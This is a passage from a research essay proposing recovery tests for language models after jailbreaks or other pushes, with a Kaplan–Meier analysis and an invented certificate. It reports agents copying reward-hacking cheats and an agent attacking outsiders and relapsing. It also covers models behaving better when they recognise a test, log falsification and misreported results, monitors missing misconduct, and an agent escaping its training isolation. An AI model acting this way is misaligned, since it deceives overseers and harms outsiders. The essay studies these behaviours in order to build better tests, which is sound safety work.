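None of the 16 clarifications asked for a clean-up, but most people would expect a human security tester to do one without being asked after learning that the target belonged to a stranger. However, cleaning up requires more unsanctioned contact with the stranger's project, and a clumsy repair could destroy the evidence of what happened. Often the best response would be to stop, tell the people running the exercise and let them decide what to do next. A scorer therefore shouldn't automatically prefer an agent that rushes to delete things.

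Whether an agent will admit misconduct is hard to test with questions alone. Mythos 5 could say, when asked, that the attack was harmful, but an operator who suspects nothing won't ask. Monitoring may not help much either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which its monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

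Some replays also contained something like a relapse. A model reasoned about the harm to one outsider, dropped its plan to attack them, and later attacked the maintainer. A test that ended at the first sign of restraint would have counted this as a recovery.

### Cheating as a disturbance

Someone else's misconduct can also disturb an agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. All were preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed the design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the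 test's wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also varied the size of the push, by changing the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
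|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the effect came from the first cheat. Luna's cheating rate was already 44% with no cheats in view, compared with 7% when Luna agents worked alone. The difference is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, so the team setting was already pushing agents to cheat before any teammate had done so.

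Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Vaid also had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads for two reasons. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and it shows agents a method that works when every honest solution fails. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

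A warning in the team chat from an honest teammate was more effective, if it came in time. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

In one experiment, which was close to a continuation test, Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 cheated again. All 84 cheated when the identical code appeared as a teammate's. Agents copied cheats that other agents had really written in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. A continuation test that uses a made-up history may therefore push agents much less than one that uses a real history. AISI avoided this problem by starting from a real transcript.

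These rates mostly describe Luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, since another group found that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

In larger groups, cheating could spread. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But the planted agent never stopped cheating, so we can't tell whether the group would have recovered without it. On the other problem, no agent copied the cheat in any of 3,055 submissions.

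### Once the cause is gone

Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record to test whether cheating would continue without an accepted cheat to see. Of the agents that had seen one on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The earlier cheat was still in the conversation, however, along with whatever the agent had done in response.

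If nearly all the agents in the first group cheated on the first problem, as agents did in similar experiments, then about 30% of them recovered. Even a full return to the baseline would have left about a third of agents cheating, so this is another case where a tester also needs an absolute limit.

Vaid then gave the second problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes. The rate was 39%, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. With 168 agents in each condition, that seven-point gap could easily be chance. So most of the habit disappeared with the conversation, much as deleting the user's argument restored the factual answers in Shnaidman's experiment.

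A fresh start from a summary doesn't always stop an agent from misbehaving, since Mythos 5 had one in AISI's replays and went on attacking. One important difference from Vaid's fresh agents is probably the purpose of the summary. Those agents had a new problem to solve, while Mythos 5 had the same unfinished task and a ranked list of next steps, most of which were part of the attack.

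## A recovery test for language models, step by step

Researchers have tried parts of a recovery test on models, but no published test seems to combine them as rocket engineers do. The procedure proposed here takes its outline from rocket engine testing and some of its details from experiments on models. Nobody has shown that its results would predict how a model behaves in use.

### What others have proposed

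*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. For two hours, 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a small language model, mostly in Italian. The researchers analysed 597 of the conversations. They used the classifier Llama Guard to label every message safe or unsafe, and counted a recovery when a safe reply followed an unsafe one. They called the recovery absolute if the model then stayed safe to the end of the conversation, and temporary if it relapsed.

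The smaller of two versions of Llama Guard labeled at least one reply unsafe in 202 conversations, and by its labels the model recovered in 87 of them. The model might also have recovered in some of the other 115 if they had gone on longer. The students generally moved on to a new task once they thought an attack had worked, so many conversations probably ended before the model had a chance to recover. If the attack was still going on when the model gave its first safe reply, that reply is evidence of resistance as much as recovery.

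The acceptance limit could follow *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), which calls a system resilient if it returns to within a distance ν of its resting state, within a time τ, with a probability of at least μ. The general rule for engines sets a distance and a time but no probability. For a chat model, the limit might be a return to the baseline band within five turns after at least 95% of excursions.

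### The procedure

1. Fix the configuration. This means the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the amount of randomness in the model's choice of tokens, the way the service shortens long conversations, and any filter outside the model. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) takes similar care with tool-using agents, keeping prompts, tools and budgets identical while comparing ways of recovering. The tester should also fix the judge, the number of runs and the acceptance limit before seeing any results.

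2. Measure the baseline band on undisturbed runs, as NASA did for the J-2X. The runs should include harmless requests as well as sensitive ones, because a model that refuses everything after a push has not returned to normal. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) pairs each disturbed run with an undisturbed one and counts how often the two end in different states. Two undisturbed runs can also end differently by chance, so the tester needs to know how often that happens. The tester should set an absolute limit too, in case the baseline is already bad.

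3. Choose several kinds of push and grade each by strength. The tester could use role-play prompts, slow escalation over many turns, the opening words of an unsafe reply, or past misconduct written into an agent's notes. With access to the model's activations, steering is another option. Strength could mean the number of adversarial turns, the length of the unsafe opening or the size of the steering vector.

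4. Confirm that the push caused an excursion. If the model stayed within its band, the run counts towards the excursion rate but says nothing about recovery.

5. End the push. The simulated user drops the harmful aim, or the tester turns the steering off. The earlier messages stay in the context unless the real service would remove them.

6. Continue with a few neutral requests and then with sensitive ones. The neutral requests can show whether the model is still playing a character or has become needlessly cautious. The sensitive requests should be plainly worded, written in advance, and of a kind that the undisturbed model nearly always handles safely. The tester can also copy the conversation at any point, which no engineer can do with a running engine. Asking the same sensitive questions after zero, two and ten neutral turns would show whether a change of subject helps.

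7. Repeat each push with different random seeds, and repeat the whole procedure with many different pushes.

A test of an agent replaces the turns with actions and the sensitive requests with opportunities to resume the misconduct. The tester should record separately whether the agent stopped, told anyone, repaired the damage and avoided repeating the misconduct.

### When a model counts as back

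Counting the first safe reply as a recovery is risky because judges make mistakes. Suppose a model never recovers, and the judge wrongly marks one unsafe reply in ten as safe. Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so most runs would look like recoveries.

A better rule is to require three safe replies in a row and date the recovery to the first of them. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a model that never recovers would meet this rule within 20 turns less than 2% of the time. But a judge that misreads one reply may well misread the next for the same reason, so people should check a sample of the replies around each apparent recovery.

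The choice of judge can change the results a lot. Sorokoletova and colleagues compared two versions of Llama Guard with human judges on whole conversations. The smaller version agreed with the humans 77% of the time and the larger one 70%. Nineteen conversations had more than one recovery, and therefore at least one relapse, by the smaller version's labels, but only five did by the larger version's. Owiredu-Ashley used three judges and reported how often they agreed, which would be sensible here too.

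Judging replies one at a time can also miss misconduct spread over several steps. OpenAI describes a long-running model that took a series of steps to get around a scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although the model had said openly what it was doing. For agents, the judge should therefore see the whole sequence of actions.

### What to report

Six measures would cover resistance, recovery and the damage in between.

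| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Excursion rate | Share of pushes that took the model out of its baseline band |
| Peak severity | Worst score of any reply during the excursion, for example from 0 to 5 |
| Recovery time | Number of turns outside the band after the push ended |
| Non-recovery rate | Share of excursions from which the model had not returned by the end of the test |
| Relapse rate | Share of recoveries after which the model left the band again without a new push |
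| Total harm before recovery | Sum of the severity scores from the first unsafe reply until the model is back |

Total harm includes replies the model gave during the push, since a later recovery doesn't undo them. Adding up severity scores is crude, because five replies scored 1 count the same as a single reply scored 5, even though the single reply might contain working instructions for a weapon. Peak severity therefore needs its own limit, and a model that exceeds it fails the test however quickly it recovers.

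### Two invented models with the same pass rate

Suppose models A and B each give an unsafe reply to 2% of single prompts. After a successful push, the probability of recovering on each turn is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these probabilities never change and neither model relapses.

If r is the probability of recovering on each turn, the share of excursions still unsafe after n turns is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the average number of further unsafe turns is (1 − r)/r.

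| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to single prompts | 2% | 2% |
| Probability of recovering on each turn | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average number of further unsafe turns | 0.25 | 9 |
| Still unsafe after five turns | 0.03% | 59% |
| Still unsafe after 20 turns | Almost none | 12% |

Suppose a million users each push the model once, 2% succeed, and they all keep asking sensitive questions until the model recovers. Each model would have 20,000 excursions. Counting the first bad reply in each excursion, A would give about 25,000 unsafe replies and B about 200,000. A developer who had only the pass rates would have no reason to prefer A.

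A few excursions are enough to tell these two models apart. B recovers within five turns only 41% of the time, so its chance of doing so in ten excursions out of ten is about one in 7,500. Showing that A is good enough takes more excursions. If A recovers from 60 out of 60, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on its non-recovery rate at 5%. With a single failure, the same bound would require 93 excursions. Testers therefore have good reason to fix the sample size in advance, because a tester who adds runs after each failure until the bound looks acceptable will sometimes pass a model that should have failed.

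Real models may not have a constant chance of recovering. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that a related risk, that of a model becoming inconsistent, changed over the course of a conversation, and that abrupt changes of topic were much more dangerous than gradual ones. A third model, for example, might recover at once from 41% of excursions and never from the rest. After five turns it would look the same as B, with 59% of excursions still unsafe, but B would eventually recover from most of those and the third model from none. A tester should therefore publish the whole curve of recoveries against time, because the average or the figure at one turn can hide this difference.

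### Runs that end before the model recovers

Some runs will end while the model is still misbehaving. Statisticians call such runs censored, because the tester knows only that recovery would have taken longer than the time available.

Leaving out the runs that don't recover during the test makes a model look better than it is. If a test follows model B for 20 turns, the runs that recover in that time average 6.2 further unsafe turns, but the true average is 9. The average damp time for the preliminary F-1 injector probably has the same fault, as does the average of about two unsafe turns before recovery that Sorokoletova and colleagues report, which covers only conversations in which the model recovered.

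Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, show how to handle censored runs in tests of language models, although they timed failure instead of recovery. They adapted a psychology experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, more than 80% of the agents never took the small reward, so those runs were censored at step 20.

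Bogdanov and colleagues summarised the results with a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool from medical research. For a recovery test, the curve would give the estimated share of excursions that are still going on after each turn:

share still unsafe = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of runs the tester is still following in which the model has not yet recovered, and d is the number of those runs in which it recovers on that turn.

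Suppose a test produces ten excursions. Four end on the first turn after the push, which leaves 60% still unsafe. Two runs then stop because the context is full, so the tester is following only four. One of these four recovers on the second turn, and the estimated share still unsafe falls to 60% × 3/4 = 45%. One of the remaining three recovers on the third turn, which lowers the estimate to 45% × 2/3 = 30%. The last two are still unsafe when the test ends. Leaving out the two interrupted runs would have given 2/8 = 25%.

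The area under the curve up to the end of the test is the average number of unsafe turns in that period. For model B over 20 turns it is 7.9, which is below 9 because the test doesn't count unsafe turns after turn 20. The tester should report 7.9 as an average over 20 turns, along with the 12% still unsafe at the end.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone on like the others. That is reasonable if a computer crashed, but not if users leave once they get what they want, as the students in Sorokoletova's experiment did, or if a monitor shuts down only the worst runs. In such cases the tester can at least calculate the lowest and highest possible non-recovery rates. In the example above, these are 20% if both interrupted runs would have recovered and 40% if neither would have.

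### Recovery against the strength of the push

For each kind of push, the tester can plot the non-recovery rate against the push's strength. If the model has something like a trigger threshold, the curve should stay low and then climb steeply. If the curve rises gently or hardly changes, recovery depends more on chance or on some other feature of the push.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) plots a curve of this kind for agents that act through a body. It assigns each run a recovery cost, which averaged 11.6 in undisturbed runs and 36.3 in disturbed ones. As the stress became more severe, the recovery cost rose and the agents' margin for coping shrank. Even the undisturbed runs averaged well above zero, which is another reason to measure the baseline.

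How long a push lasts may matter as much as its strength. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tested robot-control models that were misled by an adversarial patch in the camera's view. An added component was meant to get the robot back on task while the patch was still visible. In one set of tasks, the three methods trained on adversarial images succeeded 41% to 49% of the time when the component started one batch of movements after the failure, and 20.5% to 22% of the time when it started after five. This isn't the same as unaided recovery, because the robots had help and the disturbance never stopped, but it suggests that testers should vary the length of the excursion and report it.

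Testing four kinds of push at five strengths would give 20 points on the graph. Running 60 excursions at each point would take 1,200 in total. Running 20 at each would take only 400, but 20 recoveries out of 20 only put an upper bound of 14% on the non-recovery rate. A sensible compromise is to use small samples across most of the range and larger ones near the strengths where recovery starts to fail.

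Weak pushes cause few excursions, and the few they cause may be unusual. Comparing two models would be fairer if both had to continue the same unsafe passages. But Vaid's agents copied invented cheats much less often than real ones, so this artificial push should only supplement the others.

### How this compares with a pass rate

Measuring a pass rate takes less compute than a recovery test because each trial needs only one prompt and one reply. Suppose each run of a recovery test has ten replies during the push and, if the push succeeds, 20 more afterwards. If half the pushes succeed, getting 60 successful pushes takes 120 runs and 2,400 replies, which is no more than many ordinary safety tests need. If only 2% succeed, it takes 3,000 runs and 31,200 replies. Each reply also takes more compute because the conversations are long.

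Even successful attackers may produce few excursions. Four of Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak. If the model had recovered all four times, the upper bound on its non-recovery rate would still have been 53%. A developer could save a lot of work by starting recovery tests from failures it has already found, for example in adversarial audits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and the monitoring of models in training and use.

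Pass rates are also easier to compare than recovery results, because two developers can run the same prompts and count the replies in the same way. In a recovery test, an attacker that adapts to the model produces a different conversation for each model, and each model has its own baseline band. To compare recovery results, developers would need a shared set of pushes, follow-up requests and absolute limits.

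Developers can raise a pass rate without making a model much safer, for instance by training it on prompts that resemble the test. They could do the same for a recovery test by training the model to apologise after a few familiar attacks. The non-recovery rate also improves if the model has more excursions that are easy to recover from. Suppose a model has 100 serious excursions and fails to recover from 20 of them. If testers add weak pushes that cause 300 trivial excursions, all of which end immediately, the non-recovery rate falls from 20% to 5%, although the model is no safer. Anyone who publishes this rate should also publish the excursion rate and the severity of the excursions, and preferably let someone outside the company choose some of the pushes in secret.

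Outside groups could do this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring.

I would not want a developer to replace pass rates with recovery tests. A recovery test starts with a push that worked, so on its own it can't show how often users will get a bad reply. A fast recovery also helps little if the first reply did all the harm. But a pass rate can't distinguish model A from model B, and for an agent with access to someone's files, that difference could matter more than one or two percentage points on the pass rate.

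### A certificate and its place in a safety case

The results would fit on a short certificate. This one is invented:

| | Recovery certificate for model A |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Weights of 1 March, system prompt 14, web search and file access, full conversation kept in context |
| Pushes | 150 pushes in English, with five seeds each: role-play, slow escalation, unsafe openings of 10 to 200 tokens, misconduct in the model's notes |
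| Limits | Back in the baseline band within five turns and for three replies in a row; no reply above severity 3 |
| Sample | 750 runs, with excursions in 212 of them, caused by 60 of the pushes |
| Result | All 212 runs met the limits; relapses after two of the 60 pushes; non-recovery rate at most 5% for comparable pushes (95% bound) |
| Not covered | Other languages, conversations of over 100 turns, changes to the weights |
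| Retest after | Any change to the weights, system prompt, tools or handling of context; any failure to recover in real use |

The bound is based on the 60 pushes, not the 212 runs, because five runs of the same push are not independent trials. Relapses occurred in two of the 60 pushes, or about 3%, but the upper bound on the relapse rate is about 10%.

A developer could use the certificate as evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because they are hard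 to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the stages at which evidence from a recovery test might be useful. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, its behaviour matters more because it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI already tests alignment before that step, and a recovery certificate could be part of the evidence.

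Recovery time would help the developer decide how much the safety case must rely on stopping the model from outside. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or system still has to notice the problem and give the order. If an agent usually returns to its task within two or three actions, the damage from a slow response may be limited. If it behaves like model B, the developer needs monitoring fast enough to catch it.

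The certificate could also supply a number for the argument. If 2% of pushes cause an excursion and the model fails to recover from at most 5% of excursions, then at most 0.1% of pushes cause a lasting failure. The 0.1% figure would apply only to pushes like those in the test, and it depends on the 2%, which is an uncertain estimate. If the developer gave the model a new tool, the figure would no longer apply until someone repeated the test with that tool.

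## Where the comparison with engines breaks down

The invented certificate for model A covers four kinds of push. Nobody knows how many other kinds exist, so the share of the danger that those four cover is also unknown. Rocket engineers had an easier task because only a few modes of a combustion chamber cause serious trouble.

### Known modes and unknown pushes

A chamber's shape largely determines its modes. In a plain cylinder, the second tangential mode has about 1.66 times the frequency of the first, and the first radial mode about 2.08 times. With the first tangential mode at 500 cycles per second, as in the F-1, the other two would be near 830 and 1,040. Engineers could list these modes before firing the engine, and one explosive charge would excite several of them at once.

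Even if the four kinds of push on the certificate were a random sample of all the kinds people will try, and the model always recovered from them, it could still fail to recover from up to 53% of all kinds. This figure comes from the same calculation that gave 35% for seven recoveries.

Like AI testers, engineers had no complete list of possible disturbances, but they knew that engines tended to respond in only a few ways. In Rocketdyne's 1966 tests, nearly all the lasting instabilities with the usual fuel ended up in the same pair of modes, whatever had started them. If different pushes also led a model into only a few kinds of bad behaviour, a tester could check recovery from each kind and worry less about how the model got there.

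That would take a low-dimensional account of behaviour, in which a few numbers predict most of what a model does. A model's position on the Assistant Axis could be one of these numbers. With five numbers and three strengths of push for each, a tester could try every combination in 243 (3⁵) pushes. With 20 numbers, it would take about 3.5 billion.

Some evidence counts against an account based on the model's character alone. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines misconduct, such as falsifying logs, by a version of the reasoning model o3 that had not yet undergone safety training. The researchers found no case of the model adopting a villainous persona, so a measure of persona might well have missed the problem.

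A fair test would fit a low-dimensional account to three kinds of push and check whether it predicts recovery from a fourth. No account has passed such a test, so the objection stands, and a recovery result should be applied only to the kinds of push that were tested.

### Harm that one reply completes

A 45-millisecond limit on recovery made sense for the F-1 because the engine could usually survive a few dozen cycles of violent oscillation. Some language model failures do their damage immediately, before the model has any chance to recover.

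After a first unsafe reply, model A averages 0.25 further unsafe turns and model B averages 9. If every unsafe reply does one unit of harm, an excursion does 1.25 units of harm with A and 10 with B. But if the first reply contains instructions for a weapon and does 1,000 units of harm by itself, the totals are 1,000.25 and 1,009, a difference of less than 1%. In that case, 1% fewer excursions by B would prevent more harm than making B recover as fast as A.

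Only resistance helps when a single action does harm that can't be undone, such as publishing someone's medical records, deleting the only copy of a database or sending an irreversible payment. Recovery matters when harm accumulates, for example when a chatbot encourages a user's delusion over many turns or saves bad advice in a memory that it will read again next week.

Agents can belong in either group. In AISI's simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues divided the attack into five stages, from looking into an outsider's project to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models often investigated an outsider, but they differed in whether they went on to develop and deliver an attack. The first two stages had no effect on anyone outside the exercise, so an agent that turned back during them would have recovered before doing outsiders any harm.

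Monitoring can also use that interval. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the monitoring to check where a whole sequence of actions was leading, as well as whether each action was allowed.

Recovery results should therefore carry almost no weight in deciding whether a model is safe to release if the worry is that it will give strangers weapon instructions. They should carry much more if the worry is that a coding agent will gradually go beyond what it was told to do.

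### Attackers who push again

A charge goes off once. An attacker who fails can try again, and can change the attack after reading the model's reply.

If each push succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Faster recovery doesn't lower that chance, but it does reduce how much of the conversation the model spends misbehaving. If the attacker pushes on every turn, the share of unsafe replies settles at s/(s + r), as in the earlier formula, where s is now the chance that a push succeeds.

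| Chance that a push succeeds | Model A, unsafe replies | Model B, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% | 83% |
| 90% | 53% | 90% |

Fast recovery defends well against clumsy attackers, but an attacker who has found a prompt that works half the time can keep sending it. Even model A then gives unsafe replies more than a third of the time.

Pushes might also add up. In the amplitude equation from earlier, the trigger threshold was 1, so the engine would damp a disturbance of 0.6 on its own. But the wave takes 0.14 units of time to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If a second disturbance of 0.6 arrives sooner than that, in step with the wave, the total exceeds 1 and the oscillation grows into a lasting instability. A test with a single charge would not reveal this.

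It is an open question whether models behave similarly, but a tester could find out fairly easily. Once the model appears to have recovered, the tester repeats the original push and counts how often it works. The tester also tries the same push in conversations of equal length that contained no earlier attack. If the push works more often after an earlier attack, the model has returned to its usual behaviour but is still less resistant than usual.

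Some tests already let attackers persist. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 includes results from a one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A week gives attackers time to learn from their failures. But such bounties usually reward any successful attack, so they mainly measure resistance.

A service can also limit repeated attacks by ending the conversation or closing the account. When one successful attack is enough to cause harm, limits like these and the model's resistance must prevent that harm, because recovery comes too late.

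### Models that notice the test

An engine responds to a blast the same way in a test as in an accident, but a language model might respond differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A recovery test follows a recognisable pattern of an attack, a sudden lull and then some plainly worded sensitive requests, so a model could behave well at the end because it has recognised the test.

Models can tell tests from real use, though imperfectly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the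 study scored highest among its own models.

Li and colleagues measured an ability that a model may not use unless asked to. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. Such comments are even rarer in real use. OpenAI looked for metagaming, its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies.

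Written reasoning probably understates how often models recognise tests. Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned that it might be in an alignment test during AISI's simulated exercises, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), every model in the study distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal layers.

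*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether test awareness affects its models' choices. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the findings. By this method, test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

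Some experiments suggest that tests make models look better behaved than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

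In *Value Leakage* (2026), a similar note greatly reduced models' bias towards their own values in their answers. Anthropic tried the reverse with Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal signals of test awareness. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and harmful system prompts, while most other results changed little.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found a gap in the other direction. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed their scores a lot, and a false description moved the scores in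 the opposite direction from a true one. How a model interprets a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test. For example, an agent that thinks the test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise have respected.

Because the effect can raise or lower scores, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Comparing a model with its own baseline doesn't solve the problem either. A strange attack may make the model more suspicious than it was during the baseline runs, and that suspicion could explain its good behaviour afterwards.

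Testers can at least measure how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour by repeating some runs with a note that states the test's purpose. With access to the model's internals, they can also try to counteract the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The paper calls test awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, and notes that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model that appeared to recognise its tests.

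Real conversations are the most promising source of evidence. OpenAI has a method that uses recent production data to predict how often a new model will misbehave. A developer could test recovery in a similar way, by having the new model continue recorded conversations in which a model had lapsed. Outside testers usually can't do this, because the conversations are private.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously even when the model said its surroundings were simulated. That is sensible, especially since Mythos 5 had said the same while attacking a real person. A good result is harder to interpret. If a note about the purpose of the test cuts a model's lapses by four fifths, as peralice's did for Fable 5.2, a recovery certificate for that model shouldn't persuade anyone by itself.

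### Learning to look recovered

Training a model to apologise after a lapse may teach it only to apologise. When researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic, only about half of the corrections it announced improved the answer. Instructing it to get back on track produced many more corrections but didn't make them more reliable.

Misleading accounts can fool people as well as automatic judges. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks, the model hardly cheated on most of them. The automatic grader flagged a few runs, and these flags at first looked like mistakes. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and that the differences mattered.

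Training can also remove the evidence that testers rely on. OpenAI found that log falsification in one test fell from 95.2% in the early version of o3 to 0.7% in the released version, while reasoning about graders and oversight in the same test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In a test with an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

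Rocketdyne also developed the F-1 against its own test, changing the injector for years until it reliably damped the large pressure wave from the standard charge. This is less worrying than training a model against its test, because an injector has no easier way to pass than to damp that wave, while a model can easily apologize without recovering.

Testers can address this problem by scoring what the model does and ignoring what it says about its conduct. They could delete apologies before the judge reads the replies, and check an agent's files instead of its report. Secret pushes also help. If the model recovers from 95% of familiar pushes and 60% of secret ones, the 60% figure is the better guide to its behaviour in use.

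Developers can still train models on their failures. OpenAI built tests from real incidents with its long-running model and found that improving the model on those tests made it behave more safely in actual use. So the danger of a fake recovery is manageable as long as the tests resemble real use and the tester looks at what the model does. The tests can't show why the model behaves better, which matters if it later encounters a situation where nobody seems to be watching.

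### Starting a new conversation

Opening a new conversation restores a chat model at once. If a reset is that cheap, why measure recovery at all?

For many ordinary chats, a reset is enough. It works if someone notices the problem, wants to fix it and loses little by starting again, and if nothing from the old conversation carries over. For example, a student whose homework assistant has started to give silly answers can open a new window. But a person in a delusional conversation may not notice anything wrong, and an attacker who has got a model to misbehave has no reason to start again.

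An agent halfway through a long job loses its work if it starts from nothing. If it restarts from a summary instead, the summary can carry the problem over, as happened when Mythos 5 resumed its attack in AISI's replays.

A reset can also fail because of stored memory. Suppose that during an excursion, a model saves a note that the user is a pharmacist who doesn't want safety warnings. If the service adds the note to every later conversation, each one begins with the push already in place.

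Files that several agents share can spread errors to more sessions. Let R be the average number of later sessions that go wrong because of the files one affected session leaves behind. If R stays below 1, the errors stop spreading after an average of 1/(1 − R) affected sessions, including the first. For example, if 20 later sessions read each bad file, and 4% of them go wrong and leave a similar file, R is 0.8 and the average total is five sessions. If 6% go wrong, R is 1.2, and the number of affected sessions can keep growing until someone removes the files.

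The effects of misconduct can also outlast the conversation in places the service doesn't control. Resetting Mythos 5 in July would not have removed its false bug report from the maintainer's page.

A tester should therefore reset a model the way the real service does, keeping whatever memory and files would survive, and then repeat the sensitive requests. Repeating the test with the memory and files wiped would show how much of the problem came from them. That share may often be small, since in Vaid's experiments, fresh agents that had only an earlier agent's notes cheated little more than usual. For a chatbot without memory, a reset button and a user who knows when to press it may help more than a faster recovery. For an agent with a shared workspace, resetting the conversation is only a partial fix because the files remain.

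### Refusing everything

An engine's oscillation also stops when the propellant runs out, but that does not count as recovery because the engine no longer produces thrust. A model that refuses every request after a push is in a similar state.

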